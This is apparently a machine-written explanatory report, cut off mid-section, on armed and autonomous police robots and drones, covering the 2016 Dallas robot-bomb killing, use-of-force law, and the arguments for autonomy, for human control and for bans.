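# Autonomous combat robots for internal security: the arguments for and against, and how machine intelligence affects control

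## What armed police robots are, where they are used and what rules govern force

An armed police robot is a ground vehicle, walking machine or drone that can use force on people and that a police or security force uses inside its own country. Bomb squads have sent robots ahead of officers since the 1980s, and most police robots in service today are still used only to observe and communicate. Some can release tear gas or fire stun grenades, and in 2016 a US police force used a robot to kill a man. Police forces, companies, lawmakers and campaigners disagree about whether robots should be armed for internal security at all. Internal security includes policing, crowd control, guarding borders and prisons, and using troops at home. They also disagree about whether a machine should ever select a person and use force on him without a human decision.

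### How much force, and who decides

Lawyers have not agreed on what counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, broadly defines one as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes that information and acts on the world. This definition covers both human-piloted drones and driverless patrol cars. For the argument about force, a robot's shape matters less than where it falls on two scales.

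One way to classify police robots is by the force they can apply. Many can apply none. Others carry less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas or an electric shock device, which police use to stop people without killing them, though they sometimes do kill. The most heavily armed robots carry guns or explosives.

The other scale is who decides to use force. With a remote-operated robot, a person at a distance makes every decision. Further along the scale, the machine selects a person and applies force by itself while a human supervisor watches and can stop it. At the far end, it does this with no supervisor watching. The last two arrangements count as autonomous here because the force goes ahead unless someone intervenes. How effective the supervisor's veto is depends on how many machines he has to watch. Some scholars cited by Isaacs and colleagues expect a single officer to supervise dozens of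 patrol robots.

A robot can sit at different points on the autonomy scale for different tasks. It may steer around obstacles and follow a patrol route without supervision but still need an operator to open a door. So "autonomous" in a police press release usually describes how the robot moves, and readers need to check separately who controls any weapon. The line between armed and unarmed robots is also unclear. US police buy very few robots with weapons already fitted, but officers can attach a bomb or a rifle to an ordinary one without much trouble. Police in Dallas killed a man with a robot that had been used for bomb disposal until that night.

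### The Dallas killing of July 2016

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas, Texas, to protest police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. Around 9 p.m. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, began shooting at police by El Centro College, a community college near the route. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. Police followed his blood trail into the college and trapped him on the second floor, where he kept firing from around a corner at the end of a hallway.

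The fullest account of what followed comes from WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station, which interviewed the officers and obtained body-camera video that the city had tried for years to withhold. The officers in the hallway had little solid cover, and Johnson's rifle rounds went through the drywall. Larry Gordon, the police negotiator, talked to him from about 30 feet away. Gordon says they talked for four hours, while David Brown, the police chief, said it was two. Johnson taunted the officers and told them he had planted bombs. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026), Gordon recalls that he offered Johnson a chance to speak to television crews and that Johnson replied that the talking was over.

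Officers on the tactical team judged a .50-caliber rifle too dangerous to fire inside the college. Rappelling down the building or breaking in through the ceiling would have exposed whoever tried it, and waiting left everyone in the hallway open to a sudden charge. Brown had asked for a plan that put no other officer in the line of fire. According to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), his officers came up with one in 15 or 20 minutes. They would put about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on a 790-pound bomb-disposal robot that the department had bought in 2008 for $151,000. Brown approved the plan while two students were still hiding in the building. By his own account, in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), he gave no guidance beyond asking how much explosive the officers were using and telling them not to bring the building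 down.

Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot and its explosive charge down the hallway by remote control, watching through its camera. Police had told Johnson that the robot was carrying a phone. Johnson crouched with his rifle up, then almost lay down in front of the robot. Borchardt thought Johnson expected officers to rush in behind it. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate pressed a backup detonator, and the explosion killed Johnson.

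The robot used in Dallas was not an autonomous weapon. A chief authorized the killing, a team chose the method, and two officers pressed the buttons while one of them watched the target on a screen. The robot provided only wheels, an arm and a camera. In *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, Blanchard (2023) criticizes journalists for blurring the distinction between bomb robots and autonomous weapons when San Francisco's police sought permission in 2022 to use robots in the same way. He argues that the two raise different enough ethical and legal problems to need separate treatment. He is right about the classification, but Dallas still matters to the debate about autonomy because it shows how quickly a police force under pressure can turn an unarmed machine into a lethal one, with no policy written beforehand.

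A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, CBS News reported in 2018 in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Brown said the choice had posed no ethical dilemma for him and that he would make it again. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, called Dallas the only known case of US local police killing a suspect with a robot, and the Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, knows of no lethal use since. The record of such uses comes from press coverage because, as Carpenter notes, no federal agency tracks them. Police in Maine have twice used a robot to deliver explosives during a standoff, both times to blast through property, and neither explosion seriously hurt anyone.

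### What is in service in late 2026

At present, the most autonomous police robots are unarmed, and a human operator fires the weapon on any robot that carries one.

Dubai's patrol car is a good example of the first kind. Gulf News (2026) describes the upgraded DPR2, which Dubai Police showed at that year's World Police Summit, as a driverless four-wheeled electric vehicle. Its software compares faces and number plates with wanted lists and looks for street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. It alerts an operations room when it finds something, and officers decide what to do. It has no reported weapon. Thailand's police deployed an unarmed humanoid patrol robot at the Songkran festival in April 2025, with cameras and face recognition linked to a command center. Many Chinese patrol robots also scan faces. In the United States, the K5, a wheeled robot from the company Knightscope, patrols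 on its own and only observes. The evidence that it reduces crime is thin. Knightscope credited it with a 46% fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, California, but the city's police chief conceded that few arrests had come from it.

China has come closest to combining autonomy and force in one machine. AnBot, unveiled in 2016, patrols by itself and carries an electric shock device that a human operator triggers remotely. A newer spherical robot, the RT-G, appeared alongside police in Wenzhou in late 2024. Its maker advertises net guns and tear gas for it, but there is no documented case of it autonomously using either on a person.

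Drones are far more common. About 1,500 US police agencies have drone programs, according to the Los Angeles Police Department (Bindman, *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*, 2026). A growing share send a drone to emergency calls ahead of officers. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018. Its drones reached life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for ground units, and operators closed nearly a quarter of cases without sending anyone. Yucaipa, also in California, started a trial on May 28, 2026, and within weeks its drones had answered more than 100 calls, arriving before deputies at 71% of them. In Dearborn, a suburb of Detroit, officers can also speak to people through the drone (Thubron, *Police drones will respond to emergencies before officers in Detroit area*). These drones carry cameras but no weapons, and the officers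 watching the video decide how police respond.

Boston Dynamics says more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police tactical units) in the United States and Canada use its robot dog Spot, which starts at around $100,000. The figure appeared in a 2025 Bloomberg article that HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* reproduced in December 2026. Italy's national police also have Spots, Athens has just given its municipal police a robot dog, and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, plans to buy several. In August 2025, Nottinghamshire Police in Britain began preparing a three-month trial of a £24,000 model whose camera can recognize guns, knives and hammers. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* lists a loudspeaker among its equipment but no weapon. Human operators direct these machines in police operations and make the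 decisions.

Unarmed robots can also help police use force. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and shot at officers. Police used Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a strong magnet hung from a drone to pull a knife from the hand of an apparently unconscious man. A rule that covers only "weaponized" robots would not cover this drone, which was piloted and carried no weapon.

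Most of the armed machines carry less-lethal weapons. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian demonstrators at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to protesting farmers in February 2024. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted remotely operated turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and over the Al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps to track a target, but a soldier decides when to shoot. Letting the software make that decision would be enough to make the turrets autonomous. In the United States, San Diego's council voted in July 2026 to accept an armored robotic vehicle worth nearly $400,000 that can break through walls and release gas. Garrick reports in *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* that an officer drives it either remotely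 or from inside. The city had borrowed one for a 31-hour standoff the year before.

More of this equipment is coming to market. Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a Taser drone in 2022, paused it and then bought a company whose drones can set off a salvo of five 165-decibel bangs, louder than a handgun. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that a draft of the city's police drone manual, from June 2026, let the superintendent approve weapons in writing. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) has announced a bill to create a federal pilot program for police drones with "non-lethal devices", for use in emergencies such as active shootings and hostage-takings. EFF, a digital-rights group that has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021, believes that companies are exploiting the lack of rules. Its policy analyst Guariglia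 (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wants US lawmakers to address the danger of armed robots in domestic policing, while diplomats at the United Nations discuss armed robots mainly as a problem of war.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case anywhere of police letting a machine select a person and then shoot, shock or gas them without a further human decision. Nobody keeps a register of such uses, so a secret or unreported case is possible. Without documented cases, much of the evidence for and against autonomous police robots has to come from human officers, remote-operated robots and war.

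### The rules on force

Evidence from war applies only in part to policing, because the law of war and the law of policing allow force on different grounds. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter because of his status, even if he is asleep or retreating, but not once he has surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by a wound. A police officer may use force on a person only because of what that person is doing or is about to do, and may kill only as a last resort. Troops whom a government sends against rioters in its own streets must normally follow the policing rules too, unless the violence has grown into an armed conflict.

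Police use of force is governed mainly by two tests, necessity and proportionality. Necessity allows force only when nothing milder would work. Proportionality requires that the harm done by the force not exceed the harm it prevents. Force can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, shooting a shoplifter who is outrunning an officer may be the only way to arrest him, but it would be grossly disproportionate. The law of war also requires proportionality, but there a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and does not count the lives of enemy soldiers, whereas in policing the main consideration is the life of the person facing the officer.

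This makes the job harder to hand to a machine. Under the law of war, reliably recognizing an enemy uniform would settle much of what a soldier has to decide before firing. A police robot that reliably recognized a knife would still have to determine whether the man holding it means to use it, whether anyone is within his reach, and whether talking to him for another ten minutes would end the matter.

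The main international text is the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. It is not a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies rely on it heavily. Under the principles, officers may use firearms against people essentially only to meet a grave threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. States should also develop less-lethal weapons, but evaluate and control them carefully.

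US constitutional law is looser. It rests on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures, which the Supreme Court has interpreted case by case. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), after a Memphis officer shot a fleeing 15-year-old burglary suspect, the Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop an escape unless they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test that force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, with allowance for split-second judgments. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected some lower courts' practice of looking only at the moment of the threat and required judges to weigh everything that led up to it.

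US law let the Dallas officers use reasonable force against Johnson without showing that it was the minimum needed, as Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, noted in arguing for caution. Under the UN text, they would have had to show this. Dallas police called the robot a "last resort" in a statement carried by 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), and the danger in the hallway was real. But the manufacturer also sold a mount for dispensing gas from its robots. Whether Dallas owned one is unknown, and the officers did not mention gas among the rejected options they described to WFAA. On the public evidence, the killing comfortably meets the American test, but whether it was strictly necessary remains open.

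The *Graham* test is also harder to apply to robots. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police policies and training assume an officer who is at the scene and may fear for his life. An officer operating a robot from a van two streets away has no such fear, and he may have had longer to decide than the split-second judgments that courts excuse. Police would then have to justify the force by a danger to someone else. The Dallas officers could still cite the danger to themselves, since they were within rifle range throughout. A future operator might not be, and after *Barnes* a court could also ask why police sent in an armed robot.

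### Four positions

Supporters of armed police robots argue that a robot has no life to defend, so it can wait where an officer would shoot. If machines come to judge better than officers do, supporters see no reason to keep a human in every decision. A more cautious camp would let police send an armed robot but require a person to decide on each use of force. Human rights lawyers and campaigners want a ban on autonomous force, partly because they doubt that software can judge when force is necessary and partly because they think no machine should decide whether a human being lives. There is also a political objection that would apply even if the software judged perfectly. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out repression, and they sometimes refuse. A ruler with enough obedient machines would no longer have to worry about refusals.

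## The case for sending armed machines in place of officers

Police officers who kill someone often justify it by saying that they feared for their own lives. Supporters of armed robots begin their argument with this justification. Ryan Calo, a law professor who has long worried about the militarization of police, told Michigan Public (2022) that most of it disappears if police send in a machine instead. No officer is in danger, so there is no need to kill to protect one.

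After the Dallas killing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technology, pointed out that officers who are in danger, or only believe they are, can panic and shoot without need. It suggested that this may be why an officer shot Philando Castile dead at a traffic stop in Minnesota the day before the Dallas march.

### A machine has no life to defend

Suppose a man stands alone in a yard with a pistol in his waistband and ignores orders to raise his hands. An officer who waits to see whether he will draw may be killed, so the officer has a strong reason to shoot early. A robot can wait until the man draws or even fires, and it can move closer to get a better view or to let a negotiator talk to him. If he shoots the robot, the police lose only equipment, so it does not need to fire at all unless someone else is in range.

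Police already make this argument for machines they drive themselves. San Diego's police said their new armored vehicle would let teams approach a threat safely, bring quicker surrenders and release gas more safely than officers could by throwing canisters. Garrick reports that they called it "a shield, not a sword". Ivan Sun, a University of Delaware professor who studies policing, told a scientific conference in early 2026 that robots could survive gunshots and stabbings and chase suspects over long distances without tiring. According to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*, he expects robots to use force before long, but to assist officers rather than replace them.

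This argument favors less-lethal weapons, because if a robot has no need to defend itself, the main remaining reason for it to kill is a threat to someone else. In *San Francisco Vote to Allow Police Use of Deadly Robots Spurs Concern* (Silva, 2022), Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, says police should use the distance a robot gives them to develop alternatives to lethal force. Many supporters agree and would arm robots only with less-lethal weapons. Those who want a lethal option usually have an active shooter in mind, and the Policing Project notes that they often say they have no present plan to use it. A rule San Francisco approved in 2022 allowed a robot to kill only when someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other option, according to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*. The city soon scrapped the rule after a public backlash.

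In a standoff with a lone man, the machine's advantage is that it can wait. With an active shooter in a school, more children could die while it waited, so supporters argue instead that it would get there before officers could.

Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, lists other advantages that apply to both situations: robots do not get tired, bored or scared, and programmers could give them objective criteria that leave less room for racial bias. He contrasts two cases. In Arizona, officers under heavy stress shot Daniel Shaver, who was unarmed, because he failed to follow their commands exactly. In Virginia, two police drones helped officers arrest an armed woman whom they would probably otherwise have shot. The Virginia case is good evidence for giving officers distance and a better view, but weaker evidence for arming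 the drones, since Sinclair does not say that they used any force.

A police force could also change the rules for all its machines at once. When a court or police chief tightens the rules on using force, every officer has to learn the new rules and remember them under stress. A software update could reach every robot overnight, although a mistake in the update would spread just as fast.

Finally, a robot can record everything its sensors pick up. Taser maker Axon proposed in 2022 that police should keep video, audio and operating data from every use of force by a robot and have an oversight committee review it, according to Government Fleet. Investigators would then have more evidence than an officer's memory of a few seconds. The recordings would help the public only if police released them, and Dallas spent years trying to withhold its body-camera video.

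### Arkin's argument, and what policing changes

The most developed version of this case is about war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist whose research the US Army partly funded, argues that autonomous robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He thinks a robot unsure of a target could follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy because it does not have to protect itself. It would feel no fear or anger, and it could have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources. It could also avoid scenario fulfillment, in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts what they expect to see. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Similarly, a police officer who expects a gun might mistake a phone for one.

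In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, whose record he considers dismal, and does not expect the robots to be perfect. He relies on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Arkin therefore wants robots to watch the humans beside them and report violations. He thinks armies might have a moral duty to use robots if they proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

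Arkin's proposed mechanism is an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before the robot can carry it out. His paper for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, describes two checks. The attack must break none of the prohibitions that programmers have taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a human commander must have given the robot an obligation that covers the attack. If either check fails, the robot does not fire.

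The second check does not carry over to policing because a police chief, unlike an army commander, cannot lawfully order attacks on a whole class of people. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, points out that police have no hostile enemy to fight, and Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former officer quoted by MercatorNet, says the people police must protect include some who do bad things. A police version of the governor would have to apply the tests of threat and necessity to a particular person, which is much harder to program than a list of prohibited targets.

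Arkin relies on what he calls bounded morality, meaning that the robot has to behave well only in the narrow situations for which engineers designed it. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone, and high-intensity war between states. He does not propose such robots for current counterinsurgency campaigns. Ordinary police patrol is more like those campaigns than like a tank battle, since suspects wear no uniform and bystanders are everywhere. A police force that took his argument seriously would therefore start with narrow tasks, such as a gunman barricaded alone in a building. It would also need a new baseline, because answers from troops in Iraq are little evidence of how trained officers behave on a similar call at home.

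The argument is stronger in policing than in war in one respect, though. A robot does not need to protect itself, which in war matters mainly when someone's identity is unclear. The threat that justifies a police killing is often a threat to the officer, so sending a robot in the officer's place should prevent a larger share of killings.

In 2017 Arkin thought such machines were probably a decade or two away, and he has never said that they are ready. He supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards but opposed a permanent ban as premature.

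### Rick Smith's plan to replace the police gun

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, wants police to stop needing guns. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company's mission as making the bullet obsolete and sets a goal of halving gun deaths between US police and the public by 2033. Axon, which sells Tasers, body cameras and drones and whose revenue reached $2.8 billion in 2025, would profit if police agreed. Smith writes that these deaths fell in 2025 to nearly 10% below their peak, though he concedes it is too early to credit his products. He also cites a large county sheriff's office that reported 42% fewer shootings by deputies and named the latest Taser and Axon's virtual-reality training as contributing factors.

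Josh Isner, Axon's president, told The Motley Fool, an investment publisher, that a less-lethal weapon can spare both the person who would have died and the officer who would have had to live with the killing. He accepted that such a weapon cannot replace the gun in every case.

A drone would let police use a Taser without standing near the person. Using a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings, Axon, which makes the Taser, estimated that a better handheld model could reduce such shootings by around 40%, that police could likely have used a less-lethal drone instead in 57% of them, and that the two together might avert up to 72%. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) reports that Axon did not explain how it reached these numbers when asked. They are best read as the company's guess at how often a drone might have been useful. They do not show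 how often one would have been nearby, reached the person and stopped him.

On June 2, 2022, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would sit in ceiling housings like those of smoke detectors until a trained operator launched one. Barrett (2022) reported Smith's complaint that the only viable answer to a mass shooter today is another person with a gun. In Police Magazine, Smith called a remotely operated drone "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting".

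He had sketched the idea in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, using a fictional shooting at a daycare center. In the scenario, software detects the gunfire, works out its direction and drops a drone from its mount within a second. The drone's camera looks for muzzle flashes. Police at a distance, not the software, then decide to fire the Taser, and they do so within two seconds of the first shot.

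A few weeks before Smith announced the school plan, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a much smaller one, a pilot study in which police would have used a Taser drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. He did not consult the board before announcing the school plan, and nine of its 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to constant surveillance of schools and public places and wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Smith paused the program and told Government Fleet that the school drone was "an idea, not a product". In 2023 Axon was not selling such a drone but was still exploring one.

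### Drones in schools

Another company, Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, has since put drones into a school. It keeps them in wall-mounted boxes and flies them remotely. The drones weigh about two pounds, carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram a person at 60 to 70 miles an hour. When a staff member raises the alarm, the company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, argues in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) that most mass shootings are over in two minutes, while responders take three to eight minutes to arrive. In Uvalde, police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman.

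The company says its pilots would base their use of force on what the attacker does. According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), they would first talk by two-way radio to a child walking down a corridor with a gun, but would immediately use gel or ram him if he was shooting. In either case, they would stream video to police, who could use it to find the attacker.

Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, counted eight schools in Florida and Georgia that planned to try the system with state money. Florida's legislature gave $557,000 to three districts. The service costs about $8 per student a month, according to Hartman (2026) in *Photos*. That is around $163,000 a year for a school with 1,700 students, the size of Deltona High School in Florida. Deltona planned for 39 drones and was the first to go live. Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*,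 reported that as of mid-October 2026 the other schools had not gone live and nobody had used the drones in a real shooting. In an emergency, the company's operators can use force without waiting for police approval.

Mike Chitwood, the local sheriff, calls the drones "the future". The public evidence so far comes from drills and demonstrations, in which the drones knocked down a punching dummy and circled a plastic mannequin until an officer tackled it. Kenneth Trump, a school-security consultant, sees too many variables and a high risk of unintended consequences.

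### Why let the machine decide

The arguments from self-defense and recording, and Smith's plan, apply equally to remote-operated robots. Arkin's argument depends on software that decides on the use of force. So do the hopes of reducing bias through programmed criteria and of changing the rules for every robot overnight. Another argument for autonomy is that remote control fails when police most need it.

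Walls weaken radio signals, and an attacker can jam them. Deltona's pilots sit about 1,000 miles away in Austin, so they depend on every link in between. Arkin made the same point about war in a 2017 paper, writing that a robot must keep working, as a soldier would, when communications fail. Police would have to choose in advance whether a robot that loses contact stops, which would let anyone with a jammer disable it, or carries on, in which case any force it uses would be autonomous.

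A second argument is that armed machines could reduce the number of officers needed. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a response team of at least nine people: several pilots, someone to track the attacker, someone to choose camera views, a tactical commander and four liaisons. One team can cover many schools because shootings are rare. For routine patrol, Sinclair notes that a remotely piloted robot saves no staff, since it only moves an officer from the street to a control room, but that a fully autonomous one could replace an officer, or two where officers work in pairs. However, Sinclair would allow robots less lethal force as their autonomy increased, and would not give autonomous ones weapons designed only to kill.

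Supporters also argue that autonomous machines would act faster, since a gunman can kill someone in the time it takes an operator to understand what he is seeing. This seems weaker than the argument about lost links. Most of the delay in a school shooting comes from raising the alarm and reaching the attacker, and software could do both while a person still decides whether to use force. Letting software make that decision would save more time against several attackers at once, when operators might not keep up. Campus Guardian Angel uses human pilots for its drones, and Bill King, a former Navy SEAL who helps run the company, says people find that reassuring.

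### Attackers with drones of their own

Governments have a duty to protect people, and attackers can now buy drones too. Campus Guardian Angel took its idea from the small drones used in Ukraine, and a terrorist could take the same idea. On this view, a state that refuses to use armed machines leaves its officers and citizens to face attackers' drones unaided.

Spending on drone defenses is growing quickly. Axon's counter-drone business, Dedrone, passed $100 million in quarterly revenue in 2026, and Axon's systems were used at all 11 US stadiums during the men's soccer World Cup, according to Critical Communications Review (2026). Isner told investors that governments increasingly recognize the threat, Barchart reports, though he also sells defenses against it.

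This is a good argument for machines that stop other machines. Shooting down a drone does not require software to decide whether to hurt a person, so a government could automate that and still leave force against people to officers. To justify armed robots that act against people, supporters must also argue that police could not reach the attackers behind the drones in any other way. That might be true of a building that a gang defends with drones, where many officers could die if they were sent in.

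### What would have to be true

Most of the case depends on factual claims that evidence could confirm or refute. The first is that officers' fear for their own safety explains a large share of the shootings they commit. The second is that operators who are out of danger would use the extra time to hold back. The third is that police would use less-lethal robots in place of guns, and not on people they would otherwise have used no force against. For autonomous robots, the case also depends on software recognizing a threat at least as well as an officer does, including in places its designers did not foresee.

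The case also assumes that if fewer people die wrongly, it does not matter whether a person or a program decided to use force. This is a moral premise that no trial could test.

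## The case for allowing robots only when a person decides on force

Armed robots protect officers mainly by keeping them at a distance from danger, and police can keep that distance without letting software decide whom to hurt. People who take this middle position in the debate support using robots to look into rooms, handle bombs and carry a phone to someone behind a locked door, and some would let a robot deliver force in an emergency. They object to a machine deciding whether to use force, and to police arming robots before anyone has written rules for it.

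### The fair comparison is remote control

In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, published on Dorf on Law in March 2026, law professor Michael Dorf argues that armies can already keep soldiers out of danger with remotely piloted drones. He therefore thinks supporters of autonomous weapons make the wrong comparison when they point out, as they often do, that these weapons keep soldiers alive. He grants that autonomous weapons' remaining advantages over remote control are that they are faster and don't need a link. He was writing about Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the US military use its products in autonomous weapons.

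His point is stronger for police than for armies. A military drone may fly hundreds of miles from its pilot, against an enemy with specialist jamming units. A police operator is usually a street or two away, and in Dallas he was in the same building as the gunman. Police can maintain the connection by parking a van outside, running a cable down a hallway or setting up a relay, and few suspects carry a jammer. Police can also often wait, because officers still surround the building if a robot stops responding during a standoff.

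Links between operators and robots do fail in police work. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), while two drones were supporting officers at an active shooting, a coffee maker tripped a circuit breaker in the San Francisco police drone room, which lost power for about 20 minutes. But backup power would have solved that problem more cheaply, and with much less risk, than an armed drone that could keep operating without a person.

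Losing the link would justify autonomous force only if it happened when someone was about to die, the robot was near enough to stop the attacker, and no officer was close enough to act. San Francisco's figures suggest this would be rare. Its police drones had responded to more than 4,000 incidents as of August 2026, and the uses that officers listed included car pursuits, fires and 40 SWAT search warrants. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records only seven operational uses of ground robots in the year. Officers used small throwable models to locate suspects each time, and nobody was hurt. In most of this work, police who lost the link would lose a camera view and some time.

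Police robots probably lose contact in only a tiny share of the cases where force is needed, though this is an estimate because nobody publishes a count. The hardest cases are attacks inside large buildings and attacks by people organized enough to bring jammers. Many people could die in one such attack, so there is still an argument for autonomy, but a wired connection or an operator on site would remove part of the problem. The argument that autonomy saves time also applies to few cases, since most of the delay comes before anyone has to decide on force.

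Dorf has no strong view about a future in which autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than human-controlled ones. He compares the question to that of self-driving cars, which many US jurisdictions already allow. So the comparison with remote control makes a good case for keeping a person in charge now, but it cannot show that this should always be required.

### What the lawyers would allow

The three most detailed proposals for police robots in the United States all reject autonomous force for now. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, wants a ban until there are policies on control, security and accountability (*Policing Police Robots*). Stanley (2016), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), responded to the Dallas killing in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*. He thinks the country is far from ready even to consider autonomous force. Isaacs and colleagues call lethal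 autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter" because they could malfunction and because US courts already make it hard to hold police liable.

For remote-operated robots, Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that restrain police from rules that give them latitude. People need the protection of a warrant just as much when a robot searches their home. But courts let an officer pat down a suspect for weapons because the suspect might hurt the officer, and a robot needs no such protection. By the same reasoning, they say, a man who shoots at a robot has hardly given police grounds to use force on him. Joh is less sure, and suggests that a robot might use proportionate nonlethal force to prevent its own destruction if a human authorized it. Isaacs and colleagues seem right, because if losing the robot would leave hostages unprotected from a gunman, the danger to the hostages is already a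 reason to act.

Stanley would limit remote force to extraordinary situations with a truly imminent threat to life, and he accepts that killing by remote control might sometimes be appropriate in them. Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots. Where police robots are armed anyway, they propose a strong duty to de-escalate and an electronic lock on the weapon that opens only after a supervisor has approved the force and certified that it meets the guidelines. An independent body would then review every use in public.

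They also want elected lawmakers to approve robots before police deploy them, and to define each approved type narrowly so that police must seek approval again when the technology changes. New York's police acquired a K5 and a Spot without a city council vote, using money from forfeited property. Joh, however, thinks armed machines are too serious for the rules to vary from place to place. The federal government cannot order local police to adopt a policy, but she suggests it could refuse to fund robots for any department that enabled them to use deadly force without first having specific guidelines.

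The sharpest disagreement is over less-lethal weapons. Scharre wants robots to give police alternatives to lethal force, and in The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots* he suggests tear gas and stun grenades. Stanley worries more about these weapons than about lethal ones. He argues that police see less at stake when they use them and may use them in riots, where it is hard to aim at the right person. Joh adds that the distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons is unreliable, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which US police used Tasers.

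Scharre and Stanley are probably thinking of different scenes. Gas from a robot may replace a bullet when an armed man has barricaded himself in a house, but over a crowd it may replace a loudspeaker. Isaacs and colleagues would consider allowing robotic force only where it lets police use a less-lethal weapon instead of a lethal one, a test that separates these cases. The tear gas that drones dropped on farmers in Haryana would fail this test unless police could show that they would otherwise have opened fire. But an officer can always claim afterward that he was about to shoot. Requiring him to persuade a supervisor beforehand would at least record the claim while others could still check it.

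Some would go further and ban arming robots altogether. The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robotic force, lethal or not, including using a robot to physically threaten someone. It could last until a task force had studied the products on sale, the safeguards they would need and the views of the communities most likely to face them. The ACLU would ban weapons on drones but not on ground robots, because drones are faster and more mobile and police are more likely to use them far from their operators. Guariglia was still pressing for a law against arming either in late November 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, from July 2026, gives one reason for urgency, arguing that whether US police arm their drones now depends more on the manufacturers' ethics than on law. That month Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio,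 said his company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones.

Joh doubts that a ban on lethal robots would last, because she expects police to reject it once criminals use armed robots. Isaacs and colleagues worry that if many people died in an attack that a forbidden robot could have stopped, lawmakers might rush to deregulate, leaving rules weaker than ones written carefully now.

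### San Francisco's two votes

In late 2022 San Francisco tried to write such rules. AB 481, a California law passed the year before, required police to seek approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including remote-controlled robots. The city's police had acquired most of their robots between 2010 and 2017 and had never had a policy on using force with them. An early draft barred robots from using force against anyone, but the police asked for a change, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco considers arming law enforcement robots* (2022).

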